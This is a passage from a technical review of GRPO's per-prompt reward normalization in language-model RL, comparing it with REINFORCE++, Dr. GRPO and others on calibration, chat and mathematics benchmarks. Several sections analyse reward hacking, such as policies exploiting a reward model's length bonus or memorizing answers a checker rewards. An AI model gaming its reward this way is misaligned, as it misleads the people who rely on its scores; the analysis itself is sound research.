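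With continuous rewards, unequal weights can change which behaviour is best, not only how fast the model learns it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines models that predict the probability of uncertain events and are rewarded with the log-likelihood of the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. Training with GRPO made the models overconfident, while training without dividing by the standard deviation gave calibrated predictions.

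A simple calculation shows the same effect. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, half of a group predicts 0.8, the other half predicts 0.95, and a single outcome decides all the rewards. If the event happens, the overconfident responses score 0.17 more than the others. If it doesn't, they score 1.39 less. On average they score 0.14 less, so a model that maximizes reward should prefer 0.8. GRPO's normalization makes both gaps the same size, so the overconfident responses get an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages +0.6. A larger group doesn't help, since the outcome is the same for every response in it. A divisor shared by many events would keep the rare loss about eight times as large as the common gain, so training would favor the correct prediction.

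### Clipping and repeated updates

These results all describe the first gradient step on fresh responses, but the algorithm of Hu and colleagues takes several steps on each batch. After the first step, the responses come from an older version of the model. PPO's ratio corrects for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it, so the later steps are biased whatever the advantages are.

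Clipping adds a further bias. Whether it removes a token's gradient contribution depends on the reward of the response containing that token, so the baseline identity doesn't guarantee that the removed contributions average to zero.

Wei and colleagues' objective masks tokens with extreme ratios instead of clipping the ratios, but their language-model runs still use old responses. Their mathematics runs take two steps on each set of responses, and their runs with agents that operate a computer terminal use responses from models up to four versions old. They warn that updates on old responses, together with averaging over tokens and the AdamW optimizer, weaken the link between an accurate gradient and better training. The arcsine result has the same limit, because Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive it for training that always uses fresh responses, and they show that PPO's objective doesn't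 lead to it directly.

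## Whether the extra weight on easy and hard prompts helps or harms

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation pulls training away from maximizing the average solve rate, but it could still produce a better model in a limited number of steps. Whether the model is better depends on the task, and few experiments change only the division.

### The objection and its ablation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias". Their objection applies only to using a separate divisor for each question, and they note that reinforcement-learning programs usually normalize over a whole batch instead.

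*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, repeats the objection for a group split 7–1 and says GRPO nearly "whispers" about contested prompts. This overstates the effect, because GRPO still gives an evenly split group a larger update than a 7–1 group.

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. Dividing by length lets a model reduce its penalty by writing longer wrong answers.

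"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with each on competition problems from MATH. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference in length.

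This ablation makes two changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. That division scales the advantages of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, so it can't directly favour a long wrong answer over a short one. The difference in length almost certainly comes from the other change. The similar accuracy suggests that neither change affected correctness much in this set-up, unless their effects cancelled out.

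The paper's headline result doesn't settle the question either, because the paper reports no GRPO run with the same recipe. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems). The model averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, a model of the same size from another team. The whole lead came from AIME, since PRIME-Zero-7B matched or beat it on the other four.

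The objection therefore depends on an argument about the training objective, that every prompt should get the same weight if every extra solved problem is worth the same.

### The curvature argument

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a step size adapted to each prompt. Their argument uses curvature, which measures how quickly a slope changes. The gradient gives the slope of the solve rate at the current parameters. A long step is safe where this slope changes slowly but can overshoot where it changes quickly. If the curvature never exceeds L, a standard safe step size is 1/L.

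To see how this relates to rewards, suppose a model has one parameter θ and a solve rate of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), and the curvature is p(1−p)(1−2p), which is never larger than the slope in absolute value. Both are small when p is near 0 or 1, so a longer step is safe on those prompts.

Ge and colleagues prove a general version for models in which each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the parameters. In these models, the curvature of a prompt's solve rate p is at most 4X²p(1−p), where X is the largest size of any prompt's features. Since p(1−p) is the variance of a 0/1 reward, low reward variance guarantees low curvature. But the curvature can also be low when the variance is high. In the one-parameter model, it is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is greatest.

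GRPO divides by the standard deviation, although this bound seems to imply dividing by the variance. The difference arises because the step itself changes the variance. From a solve rate of 0.05, the longest step that the proof allows could raise the rate to about 0.16, where the variance is 0.13 instead of 0.05. The curvature anywhere such a step can reach is at most 2.5X²√(p(1−p)), so the safe step size is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

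The resulting theorem bounds how large a prompt's gradient can remain after a given number of steps. GRPO's bound is the unnormalized update's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the prompt's average standard deviation. GRPO has the better guarantee when this average is below 0.4, which for a constant solve rate means a rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. The multiplier is 0.54 at a solve rate of 0.05 and 1.25 at a solve rate of 0.5.

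These limits describe the worst case, so a lower limit doesn't prove that training is faster. A small gradient doesn't prove success either, because the gradient is also near zero on a prompt that the model never solves. In the experiments, the multiplier averaged over prompts was already below 1 in the first 100 steps, when all the rules performed alike.

### The orthogonality assumption

The theorem also assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt does not change the solve rates of the others. This removes the conflict between prompts that makes reweighting harmful.

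Ge and colleagues called the assumption "mild" in a 2025 abstract. They later tested it by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of 4,950 pairs of prompts. The similarities were close to zero at first but spread out during training, to a standard deviation of about 0.13.

If 64 prompts have gradients of equal length, and the cosines between them vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, the other 63 prompts together change a prompt's solve rate about as much as its own update does (0.13 × √63 ≈ 1). The assumption is therefore reasonable early in training but not late.

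Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, whose guarantee doesn't need the assumption. It samples prompts in proportion to their reward standard deviation, then divides the advantages by that standard deviation, as GRPO does. It draws a prompt with a solve rate of 0.05 44% as often as one with a solve rate of 0.5, but gives each draw 2.3 times the weight. The two factors cancel, so the average update points along the gradient of the average solve rate. IS-GRPO keeps GRPO's step sizes without the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues object to.

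### What the GSM8K runs found

Ge and colleagues compared rules that differ only in the divisor, with the same group-mean subtraction and optimizer. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows the average final accuracy. The MATH problems were not in the training set.

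| Problems | Per-prompt divisor | Batch-wide divisor | No divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easier | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| GSM8K, harder | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |

Per-prompt normalization came first in every row, but reweighting can't explain all of its lead over mean-centring alone. The batch-wide divisor scales all prompts in a step by the same factor, yet it produced 38% to 48% of the gain. That part must come from changes in the overall step size, which AdamW doesn't fully cancel.

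Reweighting can therefore account for at most 1.1 to 2.6 points. On the harder GSM8K problems, the two divisors differ by 1.8 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so with only three seeds it could be due to chance. On the other two sets, the difference is about three standard errors.

All rules used the learning rate that worked best for the unnormalized rule, which if anything put the normalized rules at a disadvantage. The batch-wide rule divided by the standard deviation of the raw rewards in each minibatch, which gives prompts the same relative weights within an update as REINFORCE++ with baseline.

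Per-prompt normalization and mean-centring performed about the same for the first 100 steps, when the prompts with mixed groups had similar solve rates. By step 300, per-prompt normalization led by about 7 points on the harder problems, but the gap then narrowed.

Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. After training on harder MATH problems, the model scored about 2 points higher on AMC, a school mathematics competition, with per-prompt normalization than with the batch-wide rule, and about 6 points higher than with mean-centring. This comparison used only one run per rule.

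In another experiment, the researchers trained on 256 MATH problems of all levels, using three seeds, and measured accuracy on those same problems. The model solved 68% of them before training. Accuracy reached 85.9% with per-prompt normalization, 85.4% with the batch-wide rule and 86.1% with mean-centring, and the differences between these three were within the variation between seeds. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%.

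Ge and colleagues attribute the tie to the small number of prompts left to learn from, which had similar solve rates. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO can also amplify one mixed group at most 1.5 times as much as another. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence" on synthetic tasks and GSM8K. The 2026 text omits the synthetic tasks and claims a benefit only when reward variances differ between prompts.

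### A simulation that favours GRPO

The largest reported benefit for hard prompts comes from the 6,000-prompt simulation by Bay and Yearick. GRPO raised the quarter of prompts that started out hardest to an average solve rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for mean-centring alone. DAPO's filter was faster than both but required extra sampling.

The simulation gives each prompt its own parameter, so it satisfies the orthogonality assumption exactly. Training on one prompt therefore can't harm performance on another, even when hard prompts get extra weight. The simulation also includes no new prompts, so it can't test whether the gains would generalize, a question Bay and Yearick leave open.

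The simulated prompts are also easier to learn from than real ones. In the simulation, any prompt with a solve rate above zero can reach a solve rate of 1, and every correct response is equally worth reinforcing. A real language model can reach a correct final answer through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, and a checker that tests only the answer would reward it.

Part of the gap is probably due to speed. With groups of eight and equal learning rates, GRPO moves a hard prompt (solve rate 0.05) 2.8 times as fast as mean-centring does, and a medium one (0.5) 2.1 times as fast. If mean-centring's learning rate were doubled, GRPO would move the hard prompt only about 1.4 times as fast. A fair comparison would tune each rule's learning rate separately.

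### The pull toward near-certain answers

For a mathematics problem, the goal is a solve rate of 1, so it is harmless in principle for training to keep raising the solve rate on an easy prompt. However, this takes training effort away from other prompts.

Certainty is an error when the outcome is random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* tested for this error with 10,000 simulated yes/no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of "yes". A minimal model with adjustable probabilities for each category chose a prediction between 0.01 and 0.99, and its reward was the log-likelihood of the actual answer. GRPO drove the prediction to 0.99 in categories where "yes" was more likely and to 0.01 in the others.

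The study measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation. Taking ten gradient steps on each set of responses instead of one, with loose or very tight clipping, left GRPO's error at 0.239.

The same thing happened with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, trained to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes held out from training, the calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO and PPO scored 0.040 and 0.038. None of these runs normalized by response length, so the comparison isolates the effect of the division.

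The study evaluated GRPO at the same late checkpoint as the other methods, although GRPO's validation reward had started falling early. Stopping GRPO sooner might have reduced the gap.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers treated any prediction above 0.5 as "yes", all methods were about equally accurate, at 75% on the simulated questions and 67–68% on the genes. But GRPO was worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. On the simulated questions, a randomly chosen "yes" case got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" case with probability 0.75 with GRPO and 0.82 without the division.

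A short calculation shows why the predictions run to the limit. Suppose an event has probability h, and a group's predictions cluster tightly around q. If the event happens, raising a prediction slightly increases its reward at rate 1/q. If it doesn't, the reward falls at rate 1/(1−q). The average benefit of a higher prediction is therefore

h/q − (1−h)/(1−q),

which is zero when q equals h, so an honest prediction is a stable resting point. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is proportional to the same rates, 1/q or 1/(1−q). Dividing by it removes the rates and leaves

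h − (1−h) = 2h − 1.

This is positive whenever h is above 0.5, whatever q is, so GRPO would raise a prediction of 0.8 even if the true probability were 0.6.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that GRPO's advantages are nearly correct when predictions are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99, but become inaccurate once the predictions start to cluster. The more they cluster near one end, the more GRPO favours predictions even closer to that end. The pattern was similar when the reward was the negative squared error of the prediction. The study did not test batch-wide normalization.

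### What a small spread can mean

Whether the extra weight helps depends on why the rewards in a group are nearly equal. One reason may be that the model has little left to learn from the prompt. At a solve rate of 0.97, 78% of groups of eight are all correct and contribute nothing, so the division wastes little effort on such prompts. The 7-billion-parameter runs on mostly solved problems fit this case, because the choice of divisor made no measurable difference.

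On a hard prompt, nearly equal rewards may instead include a rare success worth copying. If one response in eight solves the problem, it is the model's only correct example, and a larger step helps the model learn from it. The GSM8K runs and the simulation support this, although the gain on GSM8K is small and the simulation result depends on prompts not interfering with each other.

The difference in reward between responses may also be noise from a random outcome, an unreliable scorer or a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, seven responses give the true answer and one matches the key, GRPO trains the model towards the wrong response. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also increases this group's influence relative to an evenly split one. That increase is limited with 0/1 rewards but not with continuous scores.

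GRPO treats these cases the same, because one reward of 1 among eight gives the same standard deviation whatever the cause. Developers can check whether the scorer is noisy by scoring the same response several times. They can also track each prompt's solve rate, much as IS-GRPO does with a running estimate, to see whether rare successes become more common with training. If a prompt stays at one success in eight, the successes may be lucky guesses, or the answer key may be wrong.

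## Evidence from chat training with reward models

GRPO's division by the per-prompt standard deviation should do the most harm with reward-model scores, because responses often get nearly equal scores and only the constant δ limits how much the division enlarges the differences. Hu and colleagues claim that GRPO encourages reward hacking in chat training, while REINFORCE++ resists it. They argue that GRPO compares responses to the same prompt using an imperfect score, so when the responses are about equally good, the one that best exploits a flaw in the reward model, for example by being longer, scores highest. Normalization then turns its small lead into a large advantage.

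### What the explanation predicts

Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 points for every 100 extra tokens. Eight responses to a prompt are equally good, but their lengths run from 400 to 750 tokens in steps of 50, so their scores differ by at most 0.175. GRPO divides the centred scores by the group's standard deviation of 0.057, which gives the longest response an advantage of +1.53 and the shortest −1.53. These advantages would be the same if the length bonus were ten times smaller. Mean-centring alone gives the same two responses ±0.09, and REINFORCE++ with baseline gives them ±0.18 if the centred rewards in the batch have a standard deviation of 0.5.

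The length bonus is part of the reward, so every rule in this family, including batch-wide normalization, trains the model to write somewhat longer answers. GRPO also puts extra weight on prompts whose responses differ almost only in length.

The amplification comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, not from comparing responses within a group. If this explanation is right, REINFORCE++ with baseline, RLOO and Dr. GRPO should resist reward hacking about as well as plain REINFORCE++, and all four should resist it better than GRPO.

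### Arena-Hard, mathematics and code

To compare the methods, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 chat prompts. They used a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, each a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins.

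Plain REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO's answers averaged 860 tokens, against 832 for REINFORCE++.

The researchers also tested the models on mathematics and code, which the chat training had not targeted. The average score was 82.39 before training, 85.45 after plain REINFORCE++ and 83.46 after GRPO. The table includes REINFORCE++ with baseline, which appears in the August 2025 version of the paper but not in the November version.

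| Method | Arena-Hard | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 85.45 |
| GRPO | 46.8 | 83.46 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 84.05 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 44.2 | 83.12 |

ReMax's average is probably a misprint, since the individual scores behind it average about 83.3.

The Arena-Hard scores don't distinguish these methods. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 45%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, which is more than the whole range in the table. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because all the models answer the same prompts, but variation between training runs adds to it, and that variation can't be estimated from one score per method.

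*AERO* (2026), a study of preference training that uses less feedback, found the same limit with Llama 3 models of this size. After Arena-Hard's official correction for length and formatting, the confidence intervals of its methods overlapped substantially, and the starting model ranked above two of the trained models.

The length difference is also small. GRPO's answers are 3% longer (28 tokens in 860), which is the direction the hacking claim predicts, but this is weak evidence that the model has learned to pad its answers.

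The mathematics and code results favour REINFORCE++ more clearly. It gained 3.1 points over the starting model, while GRPO gained 1.1. These tests measure how chat training affects other skills, not reward hacking, since a model could learn to exploit the reward model on chat prompts without getting worse at arithmetic. The results support the separate claim that plain REINFORCE++ generalizes better, at least for one model and one reward model.

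### The comparison that holds more fixed

Plain REINFORCE++ differs from GRPO in its baseline and KL penalty as well as its divisor. It also samples only one response per prompt, so its batches cover more prompts. Any of these could explain the difference in results on mathematics and code.

REINFORCE++ with baseline scored slightly lower than GRPO on both tests, by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard and 0.3 on mathematics and code. The two methods differ mainly in the divisor they use to normalize advantages, although they may also estimate the KL penalty differently. If dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the hacking, REINFORCE++ with baseline should have scored higher than GRPO.

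Neither difference is large enough to show that the batch-wide divisor does harm, but neither supports the idea that the divisor explains the plain variant's results. RLOO, which uses no divisor, also scored below GRPO on Arena-Hard.

The ReMax result is some evidence against prompt variety as the explanation. ReMax also trains on one sampled response per prompt, but if its true average on mathematics and code is 83.3, it gained no more than the methods that sample a group of responses per prompt. The remaining possible explanations are how plain REINFORCE++ applies the KL penalty, its batch-mean baseline, and chance.

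The November table lists plain REINFORCE++ beside GRPO, so someone who reads only that table could easily credit batch normalization for the difference. The table's missing row is consistent with the paper's advice to use the plain variant for chat.

### What the KL curves show

During training, GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose faster than those of REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking, but the two methods' penalties would produce the same pattern even with a perfect reward model.

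Because plain REINFORCE++ normalizes the penalty together with the reward, the penalty keeps its weight of β relative to the reward. GRPO divides only the reward, so its update for one prompt is proportional to

(r − r̄) − βs × (KL term),

where s is the group's standard deviation. The January 2025 version of the REINFORCE++ paper lists β = 0.01 for general chat prompts. If s is 0.5, GRPO's effective coefficient is 0.005, half as strong. This is a plausible spread for a reward model. Two responses drawn at random from such a group differ by about 0.56 points on average, which corresponds to a 64% chance that a person prefers the better one.

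The effective KL penalty is weakest on prompts whose responses receive nearly equal rewards. In the length example, s is 0.057, so GRPO's penalty on that prompt is about one seventeenth as strong as in plain REINFORCE++. GRPO's usual KL estimator, k3, also penalizes tokens that training has made more likely less than k2 does. A weaker penalty lets the model drift further and collect more reward, whether or not that reward is sound.

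If a policy were hacking the reward model, its reward-model score would rise while its score from an independent judge stayed flat or fell, as happened in Anthropic's 2022 experiment with split preference data. GRPO's extra reward did not bring more wins on Arena-Hard, which is consistent with the hacking claim. The extra reward could also have brought a real gain too small to detect with 500 prompts. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL, with an independent judge, would help to distinguish these explanations.

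The January version of the paper comes closer to an equal-KL comparison, though in a different setting. Hu and colleagues used a closed-source reward model for mathematics and plotted reward against KL. REINFORCE++ and RLOO both gained more reward per unit of KL than GRPO. Because RLOO's formula contains no batch statistics, this result suggests a weakness somewhere in GRPO but isn't specific evidence for batch normalization. The plot also can't detect reward hacking because it shows the training reward, and a model that found an easy exploit would gain a lot of that reward with very little divergence.

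The same version reports that GRPO had more trouble than REINFORCE++ and PPO with growing output length on chat prompts. REINFORCE++ and GRPO gave comparable results on mathematics with rule-based rewards.

### An ablation with a separate judge

Few published ablations seem to change only the division, train on a reward model and score the result with a different judge. The closest is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), where Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with a reward model of similar size, using 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They ran GRPO with and without the division and averaged the loss over tokens the same way in both runs, which avoids the confound in the Dr. GRPO experiments.

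GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 general instructions with a fixed reference and corrects the win rate for length. The other was the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with a correction for length and formatting.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two modified rewards that also favour variety. The first multiplies the reward-model score by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response to the prompt. The second multiplies it by the share of the other responses that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. The table shows win rates in percent.

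| Training reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard writing, with division | Arena-Hard writing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| With variety of wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| With variety of meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division raised scores by 3.5 to 7 points in five of the six comparisons. The individual differences are not conclusive. In the first row, for example, the Arena-Hard interval is 57.6 to 65.6 with the division and 64.6 to 70.8 without it, so the two overlap slightly. However, the consistency of the differences makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect is still modest compared with that of training itself, which raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.9 to 48.7 even with the division.

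The division had little effect on the loss of variety. On a test of repeated sampling, the model gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after GRPO with the division, and 2.28 after GRPO without it.

The study doesn't include batch-wide advantage normalization. REINFORCE++ with baseline gives prompts the same relative weights as mean-centring, so it should share most of the benefit, but this is an inference from the algebra. Removing the division by the group standard deviation also changes the strength of the reward relative to any KL penalty in the loss. If group standard deviations were usually below 1, the runs without the division had a stronger effective KL penalty, which could explain some of the gain.

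### Why noise matters, and why it isn't hacking

Li and colleagues explain their result with a simple model in which each score is the response's true quality plus noise. The variance of a group's scores is then approximately the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise, and GRPO scales every group to the same total variance.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and response quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Noise makes up 8% of the variance in the first group and 90% in the second. GRPO gives both groups the same weight, so noise accounts for 49% of the squared advantage over the two prompts. Dividing both groups by the same number instead gives the second about a tenth of the first one's weight, and noise then accounts for 15%.

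If this explanation is right, dividing by the standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Removing the division made little difference in experiments on mathematics problems with exact 0/1 rewards.

This argument concerns random noise, which tends to cancel out over many steps and mostly slows learning. Reward hacking needs a consistent flaw in the reward model, such as a bonus for length, which pushes the policy the same way at every step. The division enlarges both the noise and the effect of such flaws on prompts whose responses get nearly equal rewards. Independent scores in the study were better without the division, but the study doesn't show whether noise or exploited flaws caused the lower scores with it.

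Weng and colleagues measured how noisy such scores can be by scoring 16 responses to each of 100 instruction-following prompts ten times, using their combination of a checklist and an overall judgment by a language model. The sign of a response's mean-centred advantage flipped 18.6% of the time, or 11.8% when they added automatic checks of the explicit requirements. They chose prompts on which the responses differed in how many requirements they met, so prompts with more similar responses would probably produce more flips. Under GRPO, a flip on a near-tied prompt reverses a full-size advantage.

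### Open-ended training with dense scores

In the same May 2026 study, Weng and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on instruction-following, writing and decision-support prompts, with rewards between 0 and 1. One run subtracted the group mean and divided by the group's standard deviation. The other subtracted the mean and multiplied by 6, which is the same as dividing every group by about 0.167. They chose this fixed factor to keep the advantages at a similar overall size in both runs.

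The two runs looked alike at the start. Later, the run without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak in both the training reward and the IFEval validation reward. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

The main measure was the reward itself, which is also high when a model hacks it. The IFEval curve offers some protection against this, since persuasive wording can't satisfy a word-count check, but it measures instruction following and gives little evidence of whether the answers were good. Weng and colleagues present the experiment as a diagnostic. It used a less accurate grader than their main runs, with an overall score of 78.1 rather than 85.1 on a test of reward accuracy. A noisier grader would probably increase the benefit of dropping the division.

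The study's human check was small, with three non-expert annotators, and the case against the division rests on the reward curves alone.

Another of their experiments shows that changing the divisor doesn't fix a mismatched reward. They trained the same model with an off-the-shelf reward model, again without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Its WritingBench score rose by 8.3 points, but its IFEval score fell from 57.1 to 56.1. With their combined reward, which includes the automatic checks, WritingBench rose by 8.9 points and IFEval by 12.1. The choice of reward made a 13-point difference in instruction following, far larger than any effect of the divisor in the chat experiments.

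### Held-out measures outside chat

*AlphaBet* (2026) is a cleaner held-out test, though it doesn't use a reward model. It trains a language model to forecast events and rewards it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated probability is honest. The runs differed only in whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation. The researchers tested every saved checkpoint with both the scoring rule its run had trained on and one it had not.

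With the division, both scores got steadily worse during training and fell further behind those of the runs without it. The model picked the right outcome about as often in either case, but its probabilities became too extreme. The score under the rule not used as the reward also got worse, so the damage was not specific to one reward. This result extends the calibration findings on simulated questions and gene activity to forecasting, but actual events decide these rewards, so it can't show how a model exploits a flawed scorer.

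Dropping the division by the standard deviation isn't always safe. Chat rewards often combine several scores, such as a reward model's judgment and a length penalty, and a small component could disappear. In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues' GDPO paper, the format reward disappeared under mean-centring, although the correctness reward ended higher than with GRPO.

Competition within a group doesn't always lead to hacking either. *ArenaRL* (2026) trains agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning by ranking the responses to each prompt against each other. Ranking ignores how much the responses differ in quality, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win, as in GRPO. Performance improved steadily as the groups grew, and the language-model judge agreed with human judgments 73.9% of the time on two benchmarks. *ArenaRL* takes this agreement as evidence that the gains did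 not come merely from fitting the judge's preferences. The paper did not compare ranking with batch normalization, and a judge that sees the responses side by side may be harder to exploit than a reward model that scores each one alone.

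## Evidence from reasoning training

When a checker can tell whether an answer is right, training avoids most of a reward model's noise and exploitable flaws, which are the main reason to expect harm from GRPO's divisor. For reasoning training, Hu and colleagues instead argue that GRPO overfits. It rewards a response for beating the other responses to its prompt rather than for being good relative to the whole batch, and they argue that this teaches the model to do well on particular prompts. They tested the claim on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and tool use.

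### Training on thirty problems

The AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Hu and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems from 2024 and tested it on the 30 from 2025. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | AIME 2024 (training) | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
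| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

GRPO's scores look like the result of memorization. A model can score 100% on the training problems by remembering only 30 numbers, and the checker gives a remembered number the same reward as a derived one. On the new problems, GRPO scores 0.4%, which is worse than random guessing, because 16 random guesses would include the right number about 1.6% of the time.

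The REINFORCE++ model did better, but 2.5% of 30 problems is less than one problem, so the case for generalization rests on the results for 16 tries. Those are hard to reconcile with the results for one try. If a single try succeeds 2.5% of the time on average, 16 tries should solve at most 33% of the problems, and fewer if the successes cluster on the easier ones. Twelve correct answers in 480 tries, each on a different problem, would give exactly 2.5% and 40%. This is possible, but a model that solves a problem once in 16 tries hasn't learned to solve it reliably. GRPO's 0.4% must be an average over repeated tests or a different measure, because one problem in 30 is already 3.3%.

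The comparison doesn't include the untrained model's score on the 2025 problems. If that score was already about 2.5%, training with REINFORCE++ didn't improve performance on them, and the result shows only that GRPO lowered the score.

GRPO mastered the training problems within a few steps, reaching 95%, while REINFORCE++ learned gradually and ended at 71%. GRPO's test score when its training score passed 71% would show whether REINFORCE++ generalizes better or just learns more slowly. If it only learns more slowly, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might give GRPO a similar test score. Hu and colleagues report neither the learning rates nor the number of seeds for this test.

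It is also unclear which variant was tested. The results section and the table list REINFORCE++ with several responses per prompt, but the conclusion attributes the prevention of overfitting on small datasets to REINFORCE++ with baseline. The baseline variant also scores each response against the others in its group, so if the test used that variant, competition within the group can't explain the difference.

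If the experiments used plain REINFORCE++, there is no obvious algebraic reason for it to memorize less than GRPO. Once the model has memorized a problem, all its responses are correct and GRPO stops updating on it. At an average solve rate of 71%, plain REINFORCE++ would still give each of those responses an advantage of +0.64.

### Logic puzzles and MATH

The second test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must identify the liars from everyone's statements. The number of possible solutions doubles with each person, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people, fell behind from four people on, and did very badly with eight, which Hu and colleagues treat as outside the training distribution.

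GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts should have helped it on the larger puzzles, so this pattern is the opposite of what was expected. The 6.4-point gap may come from something other than the divisor, such as the KL penalty or, if this was the plain variant, the batch-mean baseline. It could also be due to chance, since the comparison reports no seeds.

In the third test, Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math base model on problems from the MATH dataset.

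| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |

The REINFORCE++ paper concludes that its method generalizes better than GRPO to AIME and AMC, which are harder than the training problems. But the gaps on these tests and on MATH-500 are too small to separate the two methods. REINFORCE++ leads by 2.08 points on AIME, about six tenths of a problem, and by 1.25 points on AMC, which is half a problem in the usual 40-problem test set. GRPO leads on MATH-500 by five problems out of 500, or 1 point, and each score there has a standard error of about 2 points.

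### Tool use

The last test is the only one that clearly uses REINFORCE++ with baseline. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, again a base model, to write and run Python code while solving math problems. They scored it on five sets of competition problems and averaged the results of 32 attempts per problem. HMMT and CMIMC are university-run contests for school students.

| Benchmark | GRPO | PPO | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
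|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.66 | 30.20 | 30.83 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.87 | 21.66 | 27.18 |
| HMMT 2024 | 17.70 | 18.43 | 18.95 |
| HMMT 2025 | 16.97 | 15.00 | 17.91 |
| CMIMC | 24.68 | 23.95 | 25.62 |
| Average | 22.58 | 21.85 | 24.10 |

REINFORCE++ with baseline leads GRPO by 1.52 points on average across the five test sets, and 70% of that lead comes from AIME 2025. On the other four sets, the average lead is 0.58 points, and GRPO scores higher on one of them. With 32 attempts on each of 30 problems, random variation in the answers adds a standard error of at most about 1.4 points to an AIME score. The 5.3-point gap on AIME 2025 is therefore probably a real difference between the two trained models. The table appears to show one run per method, so it is unknown whether a second pair of runs would reproduce the gap.

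Comparing REINFORCE++ with baseline to GRPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the divisor than the chat experiments with plain REINFORCE++ did, because both methods subtract the group mean. But the two methods also use different estimators for the KL penalty, k2 in REINFORCE++ with baseline and k3 in GRPO, and Hu and colleagues credit the estimator as well as the normalization. They don't give learning rates or say whether they tuned them for each method.

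Their protocol comes from an earlier study of code execution by Mai and colleagues. Jian Hu, the first author of the REINFORCE++ paper, and Haotian Xu, who ran the tool-use comparisons for REINFORCE++, both co-wrote that study. The test bed therefore isn't independent of the method, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Changing only the divisor

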